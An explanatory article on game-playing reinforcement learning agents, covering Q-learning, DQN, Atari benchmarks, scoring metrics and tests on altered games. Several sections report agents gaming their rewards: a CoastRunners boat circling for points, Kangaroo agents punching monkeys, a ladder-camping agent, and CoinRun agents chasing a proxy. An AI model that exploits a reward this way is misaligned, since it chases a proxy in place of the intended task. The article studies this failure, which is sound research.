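# Game-playing agents that maximise reward without understanding the game's goal, and attempts to split their learning into subtasks

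## How a game agent learns from reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. The agent takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward over time. Games suit this research because they have scores, they run fast on a computer, and their designers had no algorithm in mind. The best-known test bed is the Arcade Learning Environment, a 2013 software package that lets a program play dozens of games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the 1970s.

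Agents trained this way have matched or beaten people at many of those games. Critics object that an agent can do this without understanding what a game is about, and that it needs far more play than a person does. To judge either objection, one has to know what such an agent learns from and what it stores.

### States, actions and rewards

In reinforcement learning, a game is usually described formally as a Markov decision process. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, defines this process by five elements. The state space is the set of all distinct situations, or states, the game can be in. In each state, the agent picks an action. The transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and the action. The reward is the number the agent receives after that step, which in Atari games is usually the change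 in the score. The discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much weight a reward loses with each step of delay. "Markov" means that the current state must contain everything about the past that is relevant to what happens next.

The agent's training aims at the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones discounted. In the notation of van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, the return from time t is

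G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. A value function gives the expected return from a state, or from an action taken in a state. The second kind is usually written Q(s, a).

The discount factor, γ, helps determine which behaviour counts as best. Suppose an agent can take 0.6 points now or earn 1 point with its sixth move. At γ = 0.9, the later point is worth 0.9⁵ = 0.59, so the agent should take the 0.6. At γ = 0.99, the later point is worth 0.95, so the agent should wait. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) points out that if one algorithm runs with two discount factors, it is not clear which of the two optimal policies is better. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) notes that Atari researchers judge agents by the undiscounted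 score but train them on the discounted sum, because agents generally score higher that way.

Q-learning is a method for finding the best action values from play alone. The agent keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. After every step it corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the state the agent was in, a the action it took, r the reward it received and s′ the state it reached. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The bracket is the gap between the old estimate and a new one, which combines the reward with the best estimated value in the next state. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the gap the agent closes with each update. When every entry is right, the gap averages to zero, a condition called the Bellman equation.

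To find good actions, the agent also has to try some that look bad. A common method, ε-greedy, takes a random action with a small probability ε (epsilon) and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. Q-learning is "model-free", meaning that it learns the values of actions without estimating the transition rule or otherwise modelling how the game works.

### A corridor with a key

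In a simple example game, an agent moves along a corridor of five cells. A key lies in cell 1, a locked door stands in cell 5, and the agent starts in cell 3. It can move left or right, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. Stepping into cell 1 picks up the key. Stepping into cell 5 with the key opens the door, gives a reward of 1 and ends the game. Every other move gives a reward of 0, and the discount factor is 0.9.

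Each state combines the agent's cell with whether it holds the key. The cell number alone is not enough, because in cell 3 the agent should move one way with the key and the opposite way without it. Eight states can occur before the door opens, with two actions in each, so the table has sixteen entries, all zero at first.

With only zeros to go on, the agent wanders. Purely random moves take 34 steps on average to fetch the key and open the door, where the best route takes six. The first success changes a single entry, the value of moving right from cell 4 with the key. If α is 1, that entry becomes 1. On the next trip the agent steps from cell 3 into cell 4, where an entry of 1 now waits, and the value of that step becomes 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. In this way value seeps back along the route, one cell per trip if the agent walks straight, and it reaches the start with the sixth success. The finished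 table, rounded, looks like this:

| State | Value of moving left | Value of moving right |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 2, no key | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Cell 3, no key (start) | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Cell 4, no key | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Cell 5, no key | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Cell 1, key | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Cell 2, key | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Cell 3, key | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Cell 4, key | 0.81 | 1.00 |

The value of the start is the larger of its two entries, which is 0.9⁵ = 0.59 because the reward comes with the sixth move, after five steps of discounting. Cell 1 with the key has a value of 0.9³ = 0.73 because the door is four moves away. The agent plays perfectly if it picks the larger number in each row, which sends it left until it has the key and right from then on.

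Each entry in the table is a power of 0.9, and the exponent is the number of moves still to come after the one in question. The table records how far off the reward is but not that keys open doors, so replacing the key with a hat and the door with a lamp would not change any of the numbers.

If the key is moved to cell 4, the best play from the start is two steps to the right, worth 0.9. The old table still has 0.59 for left and 0.48 for right, so the agent walks left to cell 1, where there is no longer a key. It has never been in cell 1 without the key, so both entries for that state are still zero. If it picks left, the wall keeps it in cell 1. If it picks right, it reaches cell 2, where the old entries send it back. Unless it keeps learning or makes some random moves, it never opens the door. The four rows for states with the key, half the table, are still correct because the door has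 not moved. The other half is wrong, and the agent can correct it only by playing more, whereas a person who understood what the key was for would only need to look at the corridor.

How much the change harms the agent's play depends partly on how the designer described the game. If the two actions had been "toward the key" and "away from it", the agent would still have fetched the key from its new place, even though its table would still have contained nothing about what keys do. Perfect play is also weak evidence about the values in the table, because only the order of the entries within a row affects behaviour. As van Seijen and colleagues observe, two very different value functions can produce the same policy.

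### From a table to a network

A table with sixteen entries is easy to fill, but an Atari screen has 210 by 160 pixels in 128 colours. A table with a row for every possible picture would be far too large to store, and the agent could never play long enough to fill it. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih et al., 2013) points out that tables also keep each entry separate, so nothing the agent learns in one situation carries over to another. The paper's deep Q-network, or DQN, replaces the table with a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers called weights. The network takes in the screen and outputs one value for each action. Because all situations share the same weights, learning from one screen changes the estimates for others, sometimes wrongly.

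The 2013 version played seven games. Two years later, *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, by Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, made the method famous. It applied one design to 49 games and trained a separate network on each. The design shrinks every frame to 84 by 84 grey pixels and stacks the four most recent, because a single frame doesn't show which way a ball is moving. Three layers that scan the picture for local patterns, and a fourth of 512 units, turn the stack into 4 to 18 action values. The agent acts ε-greedily, with ε falling from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames.

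Each step goes into a replay memory as a record of screen, action, reward and next screen. Training draws 32 of these records at random and adjusts the weights to shrink, on average, the squared gap

[ r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) − Q(s, a; θ) ]²

This is the square of the bracketed term in the Q-learning update. θ (theta) stands for the current weights, and θ⁻ for an older copy that the algorithm updates only at intervals, so that the target does not shift with every adjustment. The random draws also help keep training stable, because consecutive frames look nearly alike and an agent that trains only on its latest experience can get stuck repeating the same behaviour.

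The agent gets little information about the game. Mnih and colleagues list the images, the score, the number of available actions "but not their correspondences", and the number of remaining lives, which is used to mark the end of an episode during training. In Pong, Atari's table tennis game, the agent has six unlabelled actions. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) says that two move the paddle up, two move it down and two leave it still, which the agent has to learn by trying them. The agent gets no list of objects, so the ball and paddle are patches of pixels like any others. It also isn't told the rules, or that the aim is to reach 21 points before the opponent does.

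DQN's training counts every increase in score as a reward of 1 and every decrease as −1, to keep rewards on a similar scale from game to game. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost therefore earns the same reward as eating a pellet.

Under these conditions, the network learns values that resemble those in the corridor table. Mnih and colleagues plotted its values during a rally in Pong. When the ball was still some way off, all actions had a value of about 0.7. As the ball came closer and the paddle had to rise to meet it, the value of "up" stayed high while that of "down" fell to −0.9, close to the −1 reward for losing a point. The discount factor was 0.99, and the agent made fifteen decisions per second of play, so a reward seven seconds away counted for a little over a third of its full value and one a minute away for about a ten-thousandth. The agent could not master games that require long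 plans, such as Montezuma's Revenge.

Even so, DQN passed 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of the 49 games, a landmark at the time. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) uses its successors Rainbow, IQN and DreamerV3 as baselines. Rainbow added six refinements to DQN, IQN estimates the whole distribution of possible returns rather than just the average, and DreamerV3 practises inside a learned model of the game.

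### Frames, steps and scores

Researchers report training time in either frames or steps. The Atari runs at 60 frames a second, but most agents choose an action on every fourth frame and repeat it in between, so one step covers four frames. The short benchmark, Atari 100k, allows 100,000 steps in each of 26 games. *NASDAQ* (2026), a paper on a variant of Q-learning, gives the equivalent as 400,000 frames in the original environment. That is just under two hours of play. The long benchmark allows 200 million frames, which is 50 million steps and more than 38 days of play. The 2015 DQN paper mixes the two units. It reports 50 million frames and about 38 days of play, which agree only if each "frame" is a step of four frames. Machado and colleagues recommend counting the skipped frames, arguing that how often an agent acts is a design choice.

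Raw scores are no easier to compare. Pong runs from −21 to 21, while a decent game of Ms. Pac-Man brings in thousands. Researchers therefore rescale each game so that random play scores 0 and a reference human scores 1:

human-normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

The usual reference scores for Pong are −20.7 for random play and 14.6 for a human. The copy of DreamerV3 that Lu and colleagues trained averaged −5.5, losing by five or six points on average. On a scale where random play is 0 and the human is 1, that is 15.2 / 35.3 = 0.43. The human in the 2015 study was a professional games tester with about two hours of practice on each game, so a score of 1 there means matching a skilled newcomer, not necessarily an expert. Any flaw in a game's score also affects the scale. Machado and colleagues warn that in some games an agent can do well by repeatedly collecting small rewards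 and ignoring what a human would call the main goal.

A single extreme result can distort an agent's mean score across dozens of games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) found two agents with normalised scores above 50 on the game James Bond. In a set of 55 games, a score of 50 on one game adds 0.9 to the mean, almost as much as human-level play on every game would. The median has the opposite fault, because an agent can score zero on nearly half the games without changing it.

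Their remedy, now common, is the interquartile mean (IQM), which pools the runs from all games, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. For the scores 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 1.1, 1.5 and 50, the mean is 6.7, the median 0.4 and the IQM 0.5. The IQM also needs fewer training runs to give a stable result. On Atari 100k, Agarwal and colleagues estimated that a reliable median takes 50 to 100 runs, but most published results used three or five.

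By this measure, DQN's descendants come close to the human reference on the short benchmark. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) reports an IQM of 0.84 for an agent called BBF and 0.96 for its own extension of BBF. Scores are lower on ten Atari games chosen for their difficulty, even with 200 million frames of training. On these games, Lintunen and Machado's agent, Wayfarer, has a mean of 0.54, an IQM of 0.65 and a median of 0.69. The mean is the lowest of the three because the outliers here are failures. An IQM excludes the lowest scores as well as the highest, so an agent can fail completely on a quarter of its games with almost no effect on its IQM. None of the agents in that comparison earned a positive return in Pitfall!, which is visible only in the game-by-game scores.

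## Three ways an agent can score well and miss the goal

Saying that an agent scores well without understanding its game can mean three things. The reward may differ from the game's goal, so the agent earns points by doing something else. This is a misspecified reward. Or the reward may match the goal, but something else always went along with the goal in training and the agent learned to pursue that instead. This is goal misgeneralisation. Or the agent may have no representation of the goal at all, only responses that happen to achieve it. An agent can have one of these problems without the others, and each needs a different fix.

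| Claim | What would refute it | Repair if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Misspecified reward | The best-scoring way to play also achieves the goal | Change the reward |
| Goal misgeneralisation | The agent still pursues the goal when the thing that went with it is somewhere else | Change the training levels |
| No representation of the goal | Something inside the agent stands for the goal, and altering it alters what the agent pursues | Change what the agent learns, or what its designer tells it |

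### When the reward is not the goal

The standard example of a misspecified reward comes from OpenAI's blog post *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), about an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The goal, "as understood by most humans", is to finish the race quickly and preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles, timing each lap to hit them as they came back. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

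OpenAI adds that circling earned more than completing the course in the normal way could, which is what makes this a fault in the reward. The agent learned what its reward taught. DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as a shaping reward, meaning a reward for steps on the way to a goal, and points out that such rewards can change which policy is optimal unless they are "potential-based". In that form of shaping, the designer gives every state a number Φ (phi), such as the distance covered so far, and pays the agent

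γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for each move from s to s′. Over a route of T moves from s₀ to s_T, the discounted payments add up to γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), because everything in between cancels. If Φ is never negative, a boat that returns to its starting point gains nothing from the lap. The targets in the lagoon pay again every time.

Rewards learned from human feedback can have the same fault. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) discusses an earlier experiment with Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the agent has to use a ladder to reach a key. The learned reward function rewarded the agent for getting close as well as for succeeding. The agent could complete the level only once but could keep collecting reward by standing on the top rung, so it stayed on the ladder.

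In the Atari game Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who has to climb to the top floor, where monkeys are holding her joey. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reports that punching monkeys earns more reward than climbing, and that agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and fight. Those agents had fairly high human-normalised scores but did not complete the level. When the researchers added a reward based on the distance between mother and joey, their own agents did complete it. *JAXtari* (2026), a fast and easily modified version of the Arcade Learning Environment, addresses the problem with a setting that penalises punching.

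*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) reports that the score from fighting is 4.5 times the score from the goal in the game's manual. But one of its results suggests that the reward is only part of the problem. When the monkeys and falling coconuts were removed, new agents trained in this safe game averaged 0 points after 10 million frames, the same as random play, while people averaged 12,200. Agents did learn to reach the joey in a version that also started them at random on the first, second or third floor. So agents in the normal game may have reached the joey too rarely to learn that it earned points, rather than finding both sources of points and settling on the better one. In that case, a bigger reward for the rescue would not help, but a reward for each step closer would also guide the agent to the joey.

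Some gap between reward and goal is almost unavoidable. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* calls two rewards "unhackable" if raising the expected return on one can never lower it on the other. If an agent may use any policy, including randomised ones, two rewards that rank policies differently can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, so that no behaviour earns more than any other. This result shows that an agent could exploit the gap, but a particular agent may never find it. To show that an agent does exploit it, a critic has to observe the agent doing so, as OpenAI did.

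### When something else goes with the goal

CoinRun is a simple platform game with computer-generated levels, so an agent can train on any number of them. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the original version, in which the character starts at the far left and the coin lies at the far right, with obstacles in between. The coin is the only reward. A level ends when the agent takes the coin, dies or reaches 1,000 steps.

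Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 levels of this kind for 200 million steps, with a reward of 10 for getting the coin. When the researchers put the coin in random reachable places, the agents still dodged the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end of the level, generally ignoring the coin.

The agent still picked up many coins by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), it got the coin in 59.13% of the levels with random placement, only slightly more often than a baseline agent, which got it in 55.50%. When the trained agent missed the coin, it kept moving right.

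CoinRun correctly rewards the agent only for getting the coin, in both training and testing. Langosco and colleagues use this to distinguish goal misgeneralisation from a misspecified reward. The boat in the lagoon scores highly on the reward it was trained on, while the CoinRun agent scores poorly on its training reward once the coin has moved.

The agent also has to be competent at something, or the failure is plain incompetence. The formal definition tests this by comparing two probabilities for the agent's route, τ (tau). The first, p_agt(τ), is how likely the route is if the agent is pursuing some reward, averaged over many possible rewards. The second, p_dev(τ), is how likely it is if the agent is following a fixed rule that turns each observation into an action, averaged over many such rules. Goal misgeneralisation requires a low reward and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ). The researchers calculated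 both probabilities on a small grid. A route that led efficiently to the goal's old position had a probability of 0.9999 of coming from an agent with a goal, and a route that wandered had 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so CoinRun agents are judged by watching what they do.

It was unclear what the agent had learned to pursue, since "go right" and "go to the end wall" lead to the same place. The researchers therefore made the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it and kept going in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall. They had trained the agent with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which uses an actor to choose actions and a critic to estimate values. Unlike the actor, the critic had learned to favour the wall, giving its highest values to positions just in front of it. Across 950 images, whether a coin was visible made no discernible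 difference to the critic's estimates. The actor's behaviour could come from a tendency to press right while avoiding obstacles, so goal misgeneralisation, despite its name, does not establish that the agent has an internal goal.

More varied training helps. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

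It can also be unclear whose goal the agent missed. The designers of CoinRun described the task as collecting the coin "that lies at the end of the level", and an agent that runs to the end of their levels collects it. Langosco and colleagues tested a starker case in a maze, where they trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line and then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in its training made either choice wrong, and the researchers call the result misgeneralisation only if the designer meant the agent to pursue lines.

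### When there may be no goal inside

The corridor agent had the right reward and played perfectly, but its table contained nothing about keys or doors. Whether an agent has any representation of the goal depends on what it has stored, and neither a high score nor a single odd failure is enough to show what that is. Two well-known critiques of game-playing agents are often close to the claim that the agents have no such representation, though they support it to different degrees.

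*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) compares human players with the DQN agent on the Atari game Frostbite. The player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes, each of which adds a piece, and must then get inside before time runs out. After 924 hours of play, the original DQN scored less than 10% of what a professional tester scored after two hours. Improved versions later reached 83% and 96% of the tester's score. Two of the paper's authors also tried the game informally. After watching two minutes of expert play and practising for at most 20 minutes, both had games well above the tester's average of 4,335 points.

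The paper also lists other goals that a person could adopt on the spot, such as getting the lowest possible score, coming as close as possible to 300 points without going over, narrowly beating a friend, touching every floe exactly once, and teaching someone else to play. It argues that people can do this because they learn a model of the game that serves any goal. DQN learns values for one goal and would need retraining for the next. It could not get the lowest score by picking the action with the lowest value, because each value is an estimate of future points if the agent goes back to playing for points straight afterwards.

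Frostbite also gives points for every fresh floe, so DQN earns a reward for each step towards an igloo. Without those points, the agent would have to build a whole igloo by accident before it learned anything, whereas a person can see what the pieces are for.

The complaint about Frostbite is that DQN lacks a representation of the igloo as a goal, not that the reward is wrong or that a misleading cue went along with the igloo. The list of new goals doesn't establish that this representation is missing, because DQN has no input for specifying a new goal and would fail every item even if its network did represent the igloo. The list is evidence only that DQN has no goal that can be swapped for another, which is a narrower point but still a serious one for anyone who wants a flexible agent.

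A reviewer objected that people and DQN are solving different tasks, since people arrive with years of experience and DQN starts from nothing. The paper agrees and recommends that machines should bring prior knowledge to new problems too. That is a fair reply, but accepting the objection means that the gap in hours does not measure how good DQN's learning rule is.

In *Reinforcement learning's foundational flaw*, published in The Gradient, Kurenkov (2018) imagines a friend inviting you to play a board game. The friend tells you which moves are valid, but not what they mean or how the game is scored. You lose for weeks, and barely manage to win after many thousands of games. Anyone else would have asked what the aim was, but according to Kurenkov most reinforcement learning works like this, with no earlier experience and no instruction. He calls this "pure RL" and blames it for agents that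 need a lot of data and are opaque, narrow and easily broken.

The story is weaker evidence of missing understanding than it first appears. Its player learns who won each game, so the reward matches the goal, and a person who has begun to win may well have worked out the goal too. The story does show how wasteful the training is, because the designer knows the goal but makes the agent spend thousands of games finding it. Kurenkov proposes giving the agent instructions or experience from other tasks, which need not restrict what it can learn later. The essay's complaints about narrow and brittle agents are closer to goal misgeneralisation, but it has no experiment that would distinguish a shortcut from other failures.

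### Whether reward is enough

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) take the opposite view in *Reward is enough*. They hypothesise that intelligence and its associated abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation ...". They argue that in a rich environment, an agent needs abilities such as perception, knowledge and planning to maximise its reward. In their example, an agent gets a reward of 1 for every round pebble it collects. To do this very well, it would have to recognise pebbles, understand how tides move them, use tools, persuade people to help, and perhaps set up a company, even though its reward depends only on the number of pebbles.

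They also conjecture that powerful agents learning by trial and error would acquire such abilities in practice. Their main example is AlphaZero, which trained on Go with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss and learned to balance influence against territory without anyone defining either. They don't guarantee how much experience such learning would take. Kurenkov draws the opposite lesson from AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, which needed thousands of lifetimes' worth of games to reach a level that the weakest human player reaches easily.

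In one reply, the TechTalks article *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), Herbert Roitblat accuses Silver and colleagues of confirmation bias, because they collect examples that fit the hypothesis and do not consider other explanations. Roitblat also argues that such systems owe their intelligence to representations that their designers built in without acknowledging it. Stephen Downes, a writer on learning and technology, reports a further objection, that reinforcement can only select among actions that already exist. Downes is unconvinced, answering that neural networks have kept learning to do what people making similar arguments said they could not.

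*Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) objects to combining all objectives into a single number and proposes a separate reward for each. CoastRunners would then have one reward for targets and another for the race, which would at least make the conflict between them visible. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, argues that maximising reward fails to explain knowledge, learning or language, and that the hypothesis largely repeats radical behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour by its history of reinforcement. Silver and colleagues had anticipated this comparison, writing that reinforcement learning, unlike behaviourism, lets an agent build and use an internal state.

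The most direct challenge from games comes from Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025). In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, they found that Atari agents did much worse on simplified versions of the games they had trained on. They concluded that reward alone, without the right biases and evaluations, does not produce agents "that truly understand".

The failures that Blüml and colleagues found do not refute the hypothesis. Silver and colleagues argue that an agent will acquire the abilities its environment requires, and a single fixed game may require very few. They call Go a simple environment and their Atari examples "far narrower in scope" than anything an animal faces. In the corridor, the key was always in cell 1, so knowing what keys are for would not have earned the agent any extra reward, and neither would recognising the coin in CoinRun when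 it always lies at the end. For the same reason, the hypothesis does not imply that an agent with a high score on one fixed game understands the game.

CoinRun also offers a small test of what happens when understanding the goal begins to increase reward. If an agent that simply runs right gets 55% of the randomly placed coins, and 2% of the levels have such coins, then it loses about 1% of its possible reward by ignoring the coin. That was enough to change its behaviour substantially, much as Silver and colleagues would expect. A maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues fits their view less well. It trained agents to find a piece of cheese that could lie anywhere within a region in the top right-hand corner. Looking for the cheese would have earned more reward than heading for the corner, but the agents kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large. What an agent learns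 depends on how easily it can pick up a cue as well as on how much reward the cue brings, and Silver and colleagues do allow that the result will vary with the learning algorithm and its biases.

Anyone who treats chasing points as a sign of not understanding a game should apply the same standard to people. OpenAI assumes in its post that the vast majority of humans would try to finish the boat race. That is probably true, but they would recognise that the game is a race. In Kangaroo, even the official aim is mixed. The game's description in *OCAtari* (2023), a software package that lists the objects on an Atari screen, begins with "The object of the game is to score as many points as you can" and mentions the rescue only in the second half of the sentence. A player who took the first half literally might well stay downstairs and punch monkeys, and a person told only to raise the score would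 have good reason to circle the lagoon. That person would still know that they were not racing, and could finish the course if asked. Watching the boat circle does not show whether the agent could do the same.

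## Testing a trained agent on changed versions of its game

Because a trained agent can't be asked what it takes its game to be about, researchers can instead change the game and check whether the agent still plays well. One such test moved the coin in CoinRun. Since 2024, a group based at the Technical University of Darmstadt has made these tests routine for Atari games. Other researchers have kept the game the same and searched for an opponent that can beat the agent, most famously against the Go program KataGo. Both methods evaluate how an agent plays but don't show what it has stored.

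### The procedure

The Atari test has five steps:

1. Train the agent on the original game and record its score.
2. Change one thing, such as the colour of an object or the behaviour of an opponent.
3. Let the agent play the changed game without any further training.
4. Let people practise on the original game and then give them the same change.
5. Work out how much each player's score moved, after subtracting what random play earns.

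For the last step, Blüml and colleagues define the performance change as

PC = [ (M_changed − R_changed) − (M_original − R_original) ] / | M_original − R_original |

M is the player's score and R is the score of random play in the same version. A PC of 0 means the player's margin over random play stayed the same, −1 means the margin vanished, and +1 means it doubled. Random play needs a separate score for each version because a change can make points easier for everyone to get.

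In one changed version of Pong, for example, DQN's score fell from 19 to −15, while random play scored −20.6 in both versions. DQN's margin over random play shrank from 39.6 points to 5.6, which gives a PC of −0.86. People's score rose from −15.2 to −12.2, so their margin grew from 5.4 to 8.4, a PC of +0.55, although they still lost heavily. Because the formula compares each player only with itself, a small gain can produce a high PC if the player's original margin was small.

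The changed game should be easier than the original, or at least no harder. An agent that fails on a harder version may have understood the original but lack the extra skill, and a person's score would probably fall too. A fall in score on an easier version needs another explanation. Blüml and colleagues therefore count a change as a simplification only if people keep or improve their scores, so the test's validity depends on step 4.

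Another useful control is to train a fresh agent on the changed version. If it learns to play well, the version is playable and its rewards are within reach of the learning method. Delfosse and colleagues did this for nine changes when they introduced HackAtari, the software that most of these tests use.

HackAtari overwrites the console's memory while the game runs, because the games' source code isn't public. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross ten lanes of traffic, ten memory cells hold the colours of the cars, and setting them all to zero turns every car black. Other cells control how the cars move. The first release had 50 variations of 16 games. A year later it had more than 224, across over 33 games.

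### The paddle in Pong

The best-known finding from this method comes from Pong, one of the simplest games in the set. The computer opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below. The paddle follows the ball with a slight delay, and the correlation between their heights is above 99%. An agent can therefore learn where to put its own paddle by watching the opponent's paddle and hardly looking at the ball. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the opponent's paddle may even be a more reliable cue than the ball, because the ball flickers on the Atari screen.

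The researchers noticed the shortcut in an agent whose decisions they could read as a tree of simple comparisons. The tree compared the heights of the two paddles and made little use of the ball. Ordinary deep agents have no such tree, so researchers often use saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect the choice of action. The maps for PPO and DQN agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would hope to see from a player who understands Pong, but saliency maps don't show how an agent uses what they highlight.

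The first test made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. The scores of both the deep agents and the readable one fell to the level of random play. The missing paddle might have confused even a network that does follow the ball, because the screen looked unfamiliar.

Freezing the opponent answers that objection. The opponent's paddle stays visible and plays normally until it has hit the ball, then stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. The screen looks as it did in training, but the paddle's position no longer indicates the ball's height when the agent needs it. Two memory cells hold the paddle's position, and changes to one of them have no effect and are undone at the next step. Delfosse and colleagues had to find the other cell and overwrite it only while the ball was moving towards the agent.

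PPO agents that averaged 16.0 in the original game averaged −12.6 against the freezing opponent. People scored −13.7 and −12.2, so the change took the agents from near-perfect play to about the level of a human beginner. PPO agents trained against the freezing opponent from the start reached 18.1. So the ball alone gives enough information to win, and PPO can learn to use it when the easier cue is missing.

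The researchers repaired the readable agent by removing the opponent from its list of objects and training it again. It learned to play both the original game and the version with the invisible opponent, returning the ball at steep angles that are hard for the opponent to reach.

The Pong result is clear evidence that the agent uses a shortcut, but weaker evidence about its goal. The agent might be trying to return the ball and inferring the ball's height from the other paddle, or it might only be trying to line up with that paddle. Only the second goal is wrong, but with either one the agent would play the same way in the original game and miss when the other paddle freezes.

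Not every agent fails this way. When Blüml and colleagues tested IMPALA, a 2018 actor-critic method that gathers experience from many copies of a game in parallel, its score against the freezing opponent dropped only from 9 to 6.

### Seventeen games and a comparison with people

That result comes from the largest study of this kind, published in 2025. Blüml and colleagues tested six deep agents on 17 games with a total of 32 changes. The agents were DQN, three of its later variants (C51, M-DQN and i-DQN), PPO and IMPALA. All had trained for 200 million frames on the original games, though C51 was available for only 12 of the games. Every agent's interquartile mean score was lower on the changed versions.

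For the comparison with people, the researchers chose 15 of the games and one change for each. They recruited players online and avoided professional gamers, who might do well at any version of any game. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes while the researchers recorded the scores, and then played the changed version for 15 minutes. High scores earned a bonus. The paper gives the number of participants as 134 in one place and 128 elsewhere. The 128 were those left from 160 people after the researchers excluded anyone who had stopped playing or had technical problems.

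People improved on 13 of the 15 games, and by a wide margin on 11 of them. The scores below, rounded from the paper's tables, show how differently the agents fared.

| Game and change | People | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent freezes after its shot | −15 → −12 | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 18 → 36 | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Frostbite, ice floes lined up and still | 1,373 → 7,540 | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
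| Breakout, paddle and ball coloured red | 8 → 10 | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved three pixels | 238 → 287 | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 997 → 674 | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |

Freeway is perhaps the most striking example. When the traffic is stopped, the chicken only has to walk up the screen. People doubled their score in this version, but DQN, which had made 27 crossings in moving traffic, made none.

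The comparison between people and agents is not quite even. People always played the changed version last, after about half an hour of practice, and could keep learning as they played, while the agents could not learn during the test. An example screen from the Freeway trials also showed players a message that all the cars had stopped. Some of the human improvement must therefore come from practice and instruction, which would matter a good deal in measuring how much people gain from a simplification. But the criticism of the agents depends only on the changes not making the games harder, and this is hard to dispute for Freeway with all the cars stopped.

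IMPALA held up best of the deep agents. The paper reports that it lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games, but its interquartile mean across all the variations stayed above the level of an expert human. The mean stayed that high because IMPALA started from very high scores on the original games and still did extremely well on some variations. In Star Gunner without mountains, it scored about 171,000, while the expert reference for the original game is 10,250. It scored nothing in four of the 17 games (Bank Heist, Frostbite, Kangaroo and Seaquest), but these failures barely affect an interquartile mean.

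The count of ten also needs some care, because the performance change means little when the original score is close to random. One of the ten is Bowling, where the paper reports that IMPALA's score rose from 45 to 62. This counts as a loss because IMPALA scored below random play in both versions, and random play improved by more, from 63 to 90. In Boxing, human players went from −2.8 to −0.9, which the formula turns into an improvement of about 50%, although random play beat them both times.

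Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive the objects on the screen instead of the raw image, either as simplified images or as a list of positions and sizes. Colour changes barely affected these agents. In Breakout with a red paddle and ball, ordinary PPO fell from 391 points to 4, while a PPO agent that received each object as a plain block fell only from 259 to 256. Agents that turn the objects into a readable decision tree had the smallest overall drop in performance, about 20%, and lost less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games.

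Changes to how a game plays, however, gave mixed results. The agent that saw plain blocks made 33 crossings in the original Freeway but none when the cars stopped. In Pong, its score fell only from 19 to 12 against the freezing opponent. Some of the object-based agents had trained for only 40 million frames, so their scores are not strictly comparable with those of the others. Still, the results suggest that an agent given the right objects may not learn the right relations between them.

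### A faster version of the test

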